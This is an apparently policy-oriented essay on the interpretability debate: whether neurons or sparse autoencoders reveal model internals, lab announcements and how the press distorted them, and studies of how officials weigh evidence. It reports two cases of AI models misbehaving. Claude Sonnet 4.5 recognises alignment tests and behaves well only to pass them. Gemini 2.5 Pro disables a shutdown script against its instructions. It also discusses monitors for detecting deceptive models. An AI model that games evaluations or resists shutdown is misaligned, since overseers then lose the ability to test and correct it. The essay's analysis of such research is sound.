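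Smith's most important objection for AI safety is that a system can act on something it does not represent anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it searched hundreds of moves ahead, and the reason may not be stored in any one place. Animals behave in ways that spread their genes without having that goal in mind. A model might likewise pursue a harmful goal through many separate habits, with no latent for the goal. An auditor who searched the SAE's dictionary for the goal would then find nothing, however good the SAE was.

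According to Smith, finding explicit representations may still work perfectly well for looking for examples of worrying behaviour, but it probably won't work for guaranteeing that there are none. The objection also applies beyond SAEs, because a perfect list of what every *neuron* means, which is roughly what Cammarata hopes to make, would have the same gap.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers never needed SAEs to untangle networks, because the neurons themselves are mostly readable. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, so the essay disputes evidence that Cammarata helped produce.

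If superposition caused polysemantic neurons, which things share a neuron would be almost arbitrary. Cammarata instead proposes "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and, during training, comes to detect related things, then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so a person who saw the neuron only after training might think the two were unrelated.

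Cammarata now describes the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 as a detector of V shapes, such as the outline of a cat's face or the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. These responses support the new description, since "cats and cars" would not have predicted them. The new description may still be incomplete, because Olah and colleagues had also found that the neuron responds to cat legs, which are less obviously V-shaped. In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

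The essay also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car detector appeared to spread its signal over neurons for dogs. If the network were storing the car signal in the dog neurons, later neurons should combine them to recover it. Cammarata reports that none do, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were interpretable. Cammarata blames the architecture and poor tools, and reports that after retraining with ordinary later design improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, one would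 expect the smaller networks to mix unrelated things instead.

Other research supports parts of this account and contradicts others:

- *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of the same network. They found curve detectors that were not apparent in individual neurons and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. So at least some useful features in InceptionV1 are spread over several neurons.
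- *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which data made of distinct things that rarely occur together favour individually readable neurons. With too few neurons, though, the theory predicts codes spread over many of them, which fits poorly with Cammarata's report that small networks stay legible.
- Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, found that the odd groupings of meanings in language models are not random and recur across models with different designs. That agrees with Cammarata that the groupings are not arbitrary. But they describe the associations as "not-fully-intelligible", and a grouping can have a cause without making sense to people.

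### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata's most quoted figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In those audits, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, either positive or negative. Many modern language models have neurons that can take large values of both signs, because each one multiplies two quantities:

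$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{x}) \times (\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

Here **x** is the list of numbers entering the layer, and **g** and **u** are lists of learned weights. SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values near zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, *h* has the same sign as the second factor. The neuron then adds *h* times a fixed vector to the model's internal state, so positive and negative values of *h* push that state in opposite directions.

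A neuron could therefore respond to one thing at its positive pole and to something unrelated at its negative pole, and each pole would count as responding to one thing. Counting by pole is a reasonable way to study such neurons, but it makes them look more specialized than counting by neuron would. If 90% of poles respond to only one thing and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) respond to one thing at each pole, and even those may respond to two things in total.

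People have often set the 90% beside a figure of 1.7% from 2023, when an OpenAI project that Cammarata started judged that share of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. The 2023 figure was for GPT-2 XL, a model with 307,200 neurons, and Cammarata has now looked again at a random sample of 500 of them:

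| Figure | Model | What Cammarata and colleagues counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with automatic explanations that met the project's most generous standard |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job |

The first two rows cover the same model, so the jump from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools or a different standard, not from newer models having cleaner neurons. The table doesn't show how much each contributed. With a sample of 500, chance would move the 70% by only about four percentage points either way, but the choice of standard could move it much further. A neuron with one main meaning would pass the 2026 standard but fail the 2023 one if every available explanation predicted its activity badly. The 90% figure is for a different model and a different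 unit than the 70% figure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said the move from 1.7% to 90% was not an "apples-to-apples" jump.

Cammarata likewise says the figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons in the small sets Cammarata examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata nearly left out an overall score but kept it because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

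*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives weaker evidence that ordinary neurons are readable. A language model wrote a description of each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then sorted 20 new examples by whether they would activate the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. Neurons in a network designed to use only a few of them at a time scored 0.866. This was 43% better than neurons in an ordinary network with the same prediction error, which implies that the ordinary neurons scored about 0.61. The language model was GPT-4o mini, which is fairly weak, so a better one might have scored higher on the same neurons. But the result suggests that readability depends a good deal on the network, and that the neurons in some networks are not yet cleanly readable.

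### The companion paper

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published the technical paper Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose "mixture-of-experts" design divides neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the groups for each token.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. This raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so the experts rely mostly on a few strongly active neurons. They then traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, and grouped these roles into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways. Using the descriptions, another model told passages that activate a neuron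 from random text with 95% accuracy. When a strongly active neuron was removed, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last two tests are better evidence than the first. Telling a relevant passage from random text is easy if the neuron responds to a distinctive word, and Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks can do well on label tests for that reason. Writing text that activates a neuron more strongly than any known text requires a description that is also accurate for new text.

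The paper makes a more modest claim than the essay, referring to a majority of neurons rather than 90%, and Tigges and colleagues state that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic". Their good results are mainly for strong activations, in roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. The 2.9% rise in error is an average over ordinary text. If a model behaved dangerously in one conversation in a million because of weak activations, removing them would hardly affect that average. The edge-case objection therefore applies to neurons as well. testingthewaters (2026) similarly recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a major reason for studying mechanisms was to anticipate problems in untested situations.

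The sparsity result may also be unusually favourable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, compared with 7.8% in the companion paper. The number needed per token still rose about twentyfold, because the larger models have so many more neurons. Cammarata expects larger models to be easier to understand, because their neurons are narrower and each explanation helps to constrain the others. Even if each neuron is easier to understand, an auditor could still have far more of them to read for every token.

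### Circuits made of neurons

Other teams have found neurons more useful than the SAE literature had suggested. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* summarises work by Arora and colleagues (2026), who built circuits directly from neurons. For subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the keys", these circuits used as few parts as circuits built from SAE latents and accounted for the model's behaviour about as well. Arora and colleagues also found groups of neurons for the intermediate steps of a chain of reasoning. For instance, a model has to work out "Texas" to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

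This evidence is related to Cammarata's thesis but doesn't test it, because a circuit can consist of a few neurons even if each of them also does something unrelated in other contexts. The evidence does weaken one reason for using SAEs, that neurons were too tangled to serve as the parts of an explanation. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so an auditor who studies them doesn't have to wonder, as with SAE features, whether a second SAE training run would have produced different ones.

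Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that some of the confusion comes from looking only at what makes neurons fire. They looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That figure doesn't count neurons that contribute different concepts on different occasions.

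Superposition might also exist in one part of a network and not in another. Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in that stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in the neurons. Part of the reasoning is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be right about neurons while SAEs trained on the residual stream, such as Templeton and colleagues', still address a real problem.

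In practice, neurons have performed rather like SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons without labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. They did better at steering, roughly matching trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

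### What specialists objected to

Few of the specialists' objections were about whether Cammarata had found real patterns. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. This objection has some merit, because Cammarata recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and someone who tries hard enough can find a common theme in almost any group. The best safeguard is to require each description to predict new cases, as the companion paper does.

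Nanda's other objection is that a neuron might be harmless by itself but dangerous in combination with other parts of the network. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects is part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Checking combinations would be hard for an auditor because GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. Most pairs presumably never interact in any way that matters, but a list of what each neuron does would not identify the ones that do.

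Potts said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier, according to a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Potts was not hostile to the field, having defended interpretability against its critics a year earlier. The comment came before the companion paper, which answers the complaint about evidence better than the complaint about the underlying problems. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

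Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be accurate because they measure different things. Cammarata counted parts with a recognisable job, while Hilton was referring to how the model works as a whole, including how the parts combine to produce an answer. Similarly, a person could recognise nearly every component on a circuit board without knowing what the device does.

Cammarata concedes part of this. The essay presents its claims as a working hypothesis and calls it "highly speculative" that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs. Cammarata later said that some people had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Cammarata doesn't expect to find a neat neuron for deception either. The essay describes "deception" as a useful starting point and predicts that the behaviour is built from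 smaller parts, which researchers will have to find by examining the network.

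## What research teams announced and how it was retold

Most policymakers will hear of the dispute through a newsletter, a headline or an adviser's summary, and these often differ from what the researchers wrote. In March 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a decision that other writers soon described in several incompatible ways.

### DeepMind's decision

After SAEs performed worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests, Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They planned to keep using SAEs as a tool, and denied that SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them. But they no longer expected SAEs to be a game-changer, and suspected the field had invested too much in them.

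The team changed its plans because other groups had similar results on other tasks, including steering and unlearning (making a model lose dangerous knowledge), and because the few successes against proper baselines mostly came from niche or contrived settings. Its own result would not have been enough, since a single failure might only mean that the team had picked the wrong task. But if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines.

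They also thought it extremely hard to tell which faults were fundamental and which were fixable, and they could imagine returning to SAEs if researchers made significant progress on the main problems. One hopeful sign was the Matryoshka SAE, which used a fairly small change to the training loss to reduce "feature absorption", where a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general latent should cover.

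The team planned to move on to other interpretability research: comparing related models to see how they differed internally, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. The announcement also contained good news about internal evidence, because the probe had done so well that Smith and colleagues expected developers could use probes to monitor their most advanced models cheaply.

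### Amodei's forecast and Nanda's reply

A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was far more optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he hoped for an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would probably catch a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on having one within 5–10 years. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. METR's October 2026 review suggests that the company is not close to that goal.

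Amodei was optimistic mainly because of new work tracing the steps of a model's reasoning and the auditing game in which teams found a planted objective. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, of which Anthropic had found only a small fraction, and he admitted that there was still a gap between abstract theory and practical value.

Amodei argued that it made no sense yet to mandate such scans, because nobody could say what the law should require. Amodei preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. So a legislator who wanted to make such scans a condition of release could not have cited Amodei in support.

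Neel Nanda, whose DeepMind team had made the March announcement, replied in May with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He disputes the familiar argument that people can only know whether to trust an AI by examining its internals, because a deceptive AI can fake good behaviour. He used to believe this, but now objects that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and forget to apply the same standard to interpretability. The tools for reading a model's internals also make errors, and it is very hard to prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception.

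Nanda therefore expected no current method to be highly reliable against a superintelligent system, and loosely suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda still wanted people to work on interpretability, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. If they do, even a mediocre internal test can catch deceptive models that a behavioural test misses. For example, if a behavioural test misses 20% of deceptive models, an internal test misses 30%, and their misses are unrelated, only 6% get past both (0.2 × 0.3). If the internal test misses every model that the behavioural test misses, 20% still get past both.

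One commenter who works on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are deceptive, said that convincing other people you have found a deceptive AI is a separate goal from finding one. The commenter was somewhat sceptical that anyone could convince others without evidence from the AI's behaviour.

Nanda also had to correct the essay. It was originally framed as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable path to detecting deception, but on a closer reading Nanda found that Amodei had not explicitly made that claim. Nanda changed the framing, added a note at the top and apologised. A leading specialist overstated another lab's position even after reading the original, so an official working from a summary could certainly do the same.

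### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced a larger change than the one in March. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they wrote that they had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They would now pick problems that matter for safety and try the simplest method first, whether or not it involved looking inside the model. They would measure progress with "proxy tasks", which anyone can score and which stand in for the real goal.

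Their main example came from Anthropic, where the rate of misaligned behaviour in existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. So internal methods exposed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed, but SAEs did no better at this than plain steering.

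The team explained another example without using evidence from the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they changed the instructions to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied. A headline could easily have presented the original behaviour as an AI fighting for survival.

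Looking back on 2024, the team wrote that they had made "significant tactical errors" with SAEs. They had spent months reducing reconstruction error without knowing how small it had to be for an SAE to be useful. They repeated that they had deprioritised SAEs because the technique did not justify so much investment, but they still considered it powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. They did not claim that ambitious reverse-engineering should stop, and they disagreed among themselves about how much curiosity-driven research the field needs.

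Hendrycks, who had argued against the mechanistic approach for years, thanked Nanda in a comment for announcing the change openly when "most people pivot quietly". He also called the outcome entirely foreseeable. Another commenter was dismayed and saw the pragmatic turn as one more sign that most AI safety researchers had stopped trying to solve the whole problem.

The announcement was less of a reversal than it may have looked. Nanda had been growing more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024, well before the negative results of March 2025, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda described becoming a "big convert to probes" and wanting a portfolio of methods. The interviewer, Wiblin, promoted the episode with the warning that the most ambitious vision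 of the field was "probably dead". This is a fair summary of Nanda's view only if the words "most ambitious" are kept. Nanda also said that the field had already achieved things useful for safety, in a passage quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum post about the interview.

### Gao's case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of fully understanding networks, which Nanda's team had dropped. Gao argued that a model's behaviour alone is often not enough to decide between competing explanations of it, for instance when the model may be scheming. Gao also argued that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

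As evidence of progress, Gao compares two attempts to explain simple behaviours. In 2022, explaining one behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between tokens), each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team did this by training new models to be easier to interpret, so the comparison is weak evidence about models already in use. Gao speculates that the methods could be extended to existing models.

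Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest available tests of an explanation, and that full understanding might not be possible. Gao still sees reason to keep going, because the zeros give researchers something to improve on. Given these scores, policymakers probably should not expect certified explanations of commercial models soon.

Gao's disagreement with Nanda is narrower than the two titles suggest. One commenter argued that no person could hold all the detail of an AI system in mind, and that if Gao only wanted answers more robust than today's, the goal was hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. The same commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue. Another commenter treated the post as OpenAI's strategy and was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches. Gao replied that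 the post was a personal opinion and did not necessarily represent even OpenAI's interpretability team.

### SAEs after the boom

Other researchers defended SAEs themselves. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso calls the turn against them an "overcorrection". The essay concedes that SAEs reproduce only about 80% of the variation in activations, that many latents are uninterpretable, and that SAEs had not helped Garriga-Alonso's own research at all, though that was on small networks that could be studied by hand. Garriga-Alonso defends SAEs for their potential, and thinks that finding a model's concepts is the only way to understand it fully and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. Suggested improvements include letting an SAE use earlier tokens to determine which latents should fire. Lee Sharkey's group had already dropped SAEs for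 theoretical reasons and begun to break down a model's weights instead of its activations.

Goodfire has put much of its effort into studying the shapes of models' internal representations. Its *Neural Geometry* (2026) lists posts arguing that models often represent things along curves and not just along straight directions. One post describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that does addition using circular representations of numbers. Circles are awkward for SAEs because no single direction can distinguish every point on a circle. On a clock face, for example, the tip of the hour hand is at the same height at 2 o'clock and at 10 o'clock. Several latents together can cover the circle, but someone who reads their labels one by one may never notice it.

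Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* answers "Yes—but it's complicated", and the company has kept using SAEs while it develops alternatives. One of these, the Block-Sparse Featurizer, divides activations into blocks of several dimensions. TechTalks' *Inside BSF*, a newsletter article about the new method, still calls SAEs the field's "current gold standard", more than a year after DeepMind's team deprioritised them. Two of Goodfire's own staff were less flattering in the podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. According to its notes, SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. The company remains optimistic about interpretability, and its *On Optimism for Interpretability* presents SAEs as one current method among several. Cammarata's essay on readable neurons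 also came from Goodfire, so readers should be wary of anyone citing "Goodfire's view" of SAEs.

### Who disputes what

The table sorts these positions by the three questions that people tend to run together when they ask whether interpretability works.

| | Do SAE latents match the model's own concepts? | Do SAEs beat simpler methods? | Can mechanistic interpretability supply evidence about safety? |
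|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Far from it so far, and "true concepts" may not exist | Rarely, though they help with exploration | Yes, with imperfect tools |
| Amodei | Many do, but most concepts are still missing | Not discussed | Yes, and reliably within 5–10 years |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Doubtful | No | Unlikely; top-down methods are a better bet |
| Nanda | Unproven | Mainly for discovery | Yes, but no near-certainty without breakthroughs |
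| Gao | Not discussed | Not discussed | Yes, if full understanding is possible |
| Garriga-Alonso | Partly, and better SAEs might do well | Not in Garriga-Alonso's own research | Not discussed |
| Goodfire | Only in pieces where the structure is curved | Sometimes not | Yes |
| Cammarata | Neurons are a better place to look | Not discussed | Hopeful |
| **Nearly all accept** | Some latents are readable, and dictionaries are incomplete | With good labelled examples, a probe is hard to beat | No current method can show that a model is free of deception |

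The middle column has the least disagreement and most of the experiments. The argument over safety evidence is mostly about how reliable it can become, and how soon. Amodei and Nanda disagree widely on that, but both would look inside a model before releasing it. Hendrycks and Hiscott are the only people in the table who want to scale down mechanistic interpretability as a whole, and even they recommend another way of using a model's internals.

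### Two versions of one sentence

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a May 2025 essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott, opens with DeepMind's decision, but its first sentence differs between versions. The version on the AI Frontiers website says DeepMind researchers were "deprioritizing work on sparse autoencoders, their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability". The AI Frontiers newsletter version says Google DeepMind "was deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability". A second copy of the newsletter also has this broader wording.

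Here are the versions of the decision in order of how much they say DeepMind gave up:

| Version | Who decided | What they cut back |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | The interpretability team | Fundamental research on SAEs, for the moment |
| AI Frontiers, website | DeepMind researchers | Work on SAEs |
| Garriga-Alonso | The interpretability team | All work on SAEs, in favour of probes |
| AI Frontiers, newsletter | Google DeepMind | Work on mechanistic interpretability |

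Both editions of the essay are dated 15 May 2025, and neither has a correction notice. Someone may have corrected the broad sentence on the website, or an editor may have shortened the narrow one for the newsletter, and the date does not show which. Either way, newsletter subscribers received a false account of the March announcement and were not told that a more accurate one existed.

A reader who remembered the newsletter's opening could have caught the error much further down in both editions, where Hendrycks and Hiscott write that SAEs are what DeepMind had deprioritised. But the same sentence calls SAEs a "field", which makes it easy to mistake them for the whole of mechanistic interpretability.

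Even the better wording leaves out "fundamental" and "for the moment", which makes a provisional decision about basic research sound like a settled one about the whole technique. Garriga-Alonso, a specialist who likes SAEs, went further and wrote that the team was stopping work on them and starting on probes. Smith and colleagues had praised probes but had not announced a switch to them. The exaggeration therefore can't be put down to hostility, but "they stopped" is shorter and easier to remember than what the team wrote.

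Hendrycks and Hiscott have a partial defence, because the newsletter's sentence was wrong about what the DeepMind team had announced but turned out to be a decent guide to where the team was heading. By December the team had moved away from reverse-engineering and said its new approach was not really mechanistic interpretability. It described the shift as having happened over the past year, so the change may have been under way in May. Even so, the team was still studying the insides of models in December, which few readers would have expected from the phrase "deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability".

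### Amodei's two dates

Some retellings of Amodei's essay went wrong in the opposite direction. Hendrycks and Hiscott accurately summarised it as optimism about an MRI for AI in the next 5–10 years, but others used the earlier date of 2027. The website AiNews, in *Anthropic CEO*, used the headline "We Must Understand AI Models Before 2027". Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models* also put 2027 in its headline, but its text correctly gave the goal as reliably detecting most problems.

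Developers can detect a problem in a model without understanding how the model works. DeepMind's probe caught nearly all the harmful requests in its test but revealed nothing about how Gemma processes them. Anthropic could meet its goal for 2027 with a good set of detectors and still not understand how its models work. A legislator who remembered only the headlines might wrongly conclude in 2027 that Anthropic had failed or, if the company announced success, that it could now explain what its models do.

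### October 2026

Cammarata's essay of 15 October 2026 seems to have got much wider coverage than any of the earlier statements, and people with less expertise in the field tended to praise it more. Nanda found the work interesting but called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. Potts and Hilton, who also work in the area, were even less enthusiastic. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought the essay might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". Hindustan Times printed that remark just before Nanda's doubts, without naming Roon. Some enthusiasts outside the field were more careful. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, warned in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata "may well not be right".

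The Hindustan Times headline, "AI models may not be so opaque after all", is a reasonable summary of the essay, and the article ends by calling it a mere glimmer of light. IBTimes UK led with Cammarata's claim that networks are "already clean" and put Nanda's objection in the line below. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* had the boldest headline, which said that a scientist believes he is about to solve our inability to understand AI, though the article describes an ambitious research hypothesis and not a definitive solution.

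The articles also contained smaller distortions. IBTimes UK put the 2% figure from 2023 next to the 90% figure from 2026 without warning that the two are not comparable. It also reported that the claim had "split the field", but the only interpretability researchers it quoted were Cammarata and Nanda. The others it presented as part of the split were Roon and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI safety. Head Topics told readers that AI models are "simpler than believed", whereas Cammarata had argued that their parts are readable. It also reported that South African experts urged caution, but named only one.

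The sceptics in these articles also objected to different things. Nanda's complaints were about substance, whereas the expert in Head Topics stressed that the findings had not been peer reviewed. A policymaker who heard only the second objection might think that passing peer review would settle the matter, but that would not resolve Nanda's worry about combinations of neurons.

### What a reader of the retellings would believe

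Someone who followed the dispute only through these short versions would have read in spring 2025 that DeepMind had given up on mechanistic interpretability and that Anthropic had promised to understand its models by 2027. In October 2026 they would have read that a scientist was about to open the black box, or that the field had split over whether there was a box at all. These are only a few examples, and other outlets may have done better. But the specialists' own statements changed much less. Nanda doubted from mid-2024 onwards that models could be fully understood, kept working on their internals throughout, and was not much moved by the news in October 2026.

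Researchers added to the drama with titles about popped bubbles and what interpretability will never do. *Methodological disaster zone*, Potts's commentary on a song that mocks interpretability methods, compares the field with post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Post-training researchers had embarrassments too, including reports that supposed breakthroughs came from contaminated data, but they carried on without declaring a crisis. An official who judges a field by how loudly its members criticise it will therefore think worse of interpretability than of neighbouring fields with similar troubles.

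The newsletter's version could do the most practical damage when a finding comes from a probe. If a company had reported in June 2025 that a linear probe for deception fired repeatedly during a safety test, an official who believed that DeepMind had lost faith in mechanistic interpretability would have had a ready reason to ignore the report. But in the announcement behind that belief, DeepMind had reported that probes work very well, at least for detecting harmful requests. That result gave the official no reason to dismiss the deception probe, though the probe would still need its own tests before anyone could trust it.

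An official who read in the October headlines that networks are "already clean" could make the opposite mistake. A neuron labeled "concealment" would sound like direct evidence of a motive, and the official might act on the label alone. Cammarata had warned against expecting a neat neuron for deception, but the headlines did not include that warning.

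## Experiments on how people and officials read expert disagreement

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a newsletter would lead officials to ignore a probe, or a headline would lead them to trust a neuron's label. Experiments on how officials weigh scientific evidence have mostly used evidence that nobody disputed, and experiments on how people react when scientists disagree have mostly tested students and other members of the public. Officials are also studied less often. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that surveys on AI have covered political elites less than the public or AI experts.

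### How far officials change their minds

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at the workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies. The rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Each participant estimated how much a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment, spreading probability over a range of possible effects. They then saw invented results from two studies and estimated again. Vivalt and Coville calculated the weight *k* that each person gave to the new results:

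$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + k \times (\text{result} - \text{old estimate})$$

If someone expected a gain of 2 percentage points, saw a result of 4 and revised their estimate to 3, their *k* is 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, *k* should be larger when the result is more precise.

Participants gave more weight to good news, with *k* about 0.17 higher for results above their expectations than for results below them. But when Vivalt and Coville kept only the answers with *k* between 0 and 1, where it should normally fall, the difference shrank to less than 0.08 and could have been due to chance. Only 55% of the answers were in that range, so the measurements were noisy.

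They also found signs of "variance neglect", meaning that people give too little weight to how uncertain a result is. Relative to Bayes' rule, participants overweighted vague results by about 0.12 compared with precise ones. Of three analyses, only the one that produced this figure was statistically significant, and one of the others showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. In a follow-up that gave clearer evidence, 877 online workers could spend tokens to see a study's result before guessing a programme's effect. By Bayes' rule, the most precise result was worth about 40 tokens to them and the vaguest about 5, but they offered 22 and 17. They did somewhat better when the researchers described precision by sample size instead of a confidence interval, offering 26 and 15.

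Policymakers were initially more certain than researchers, even though they knew less about the programmes. The two groups' biases did not differ significantly, so a technical background may not protect an official's advisers from bias.

Participants did take uncertainty into account when they allocated money. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw vaguer evidence on cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less to them and 5.7 points more to research. An official might likewise misjudge how uncertain an alarming finding is and still respond sensibly by paying for more tests.

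For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues offered 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials paid about $36 worth of lottery tickets that the researchers had given them. They changed their beliefs more after seeing results from large studies than from small ones, but rough calculations suggest that the difference was smaller than Bayes' rule implies. About a quarter did not change their beliefs at all. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials favoured good news, though their statistical precision was limited.

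In their second experiment, they invited some of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Attending raised the chance that a municipality was using such letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were using them. So research can change what governments do, but these letters were cheap and simple, and a trusted organisation presented the evidence with no rival expert there to dispute it.

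### The same numbers with different labels

Officials may read evidence less accurately when the subject is politically charged. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. The survey included a small table of results, which some staff were told showed whether a skin cream had helped patients. Others saw the same numbers labelled as the effect of raising the minimum wage on the incomes of the poorest 40%.

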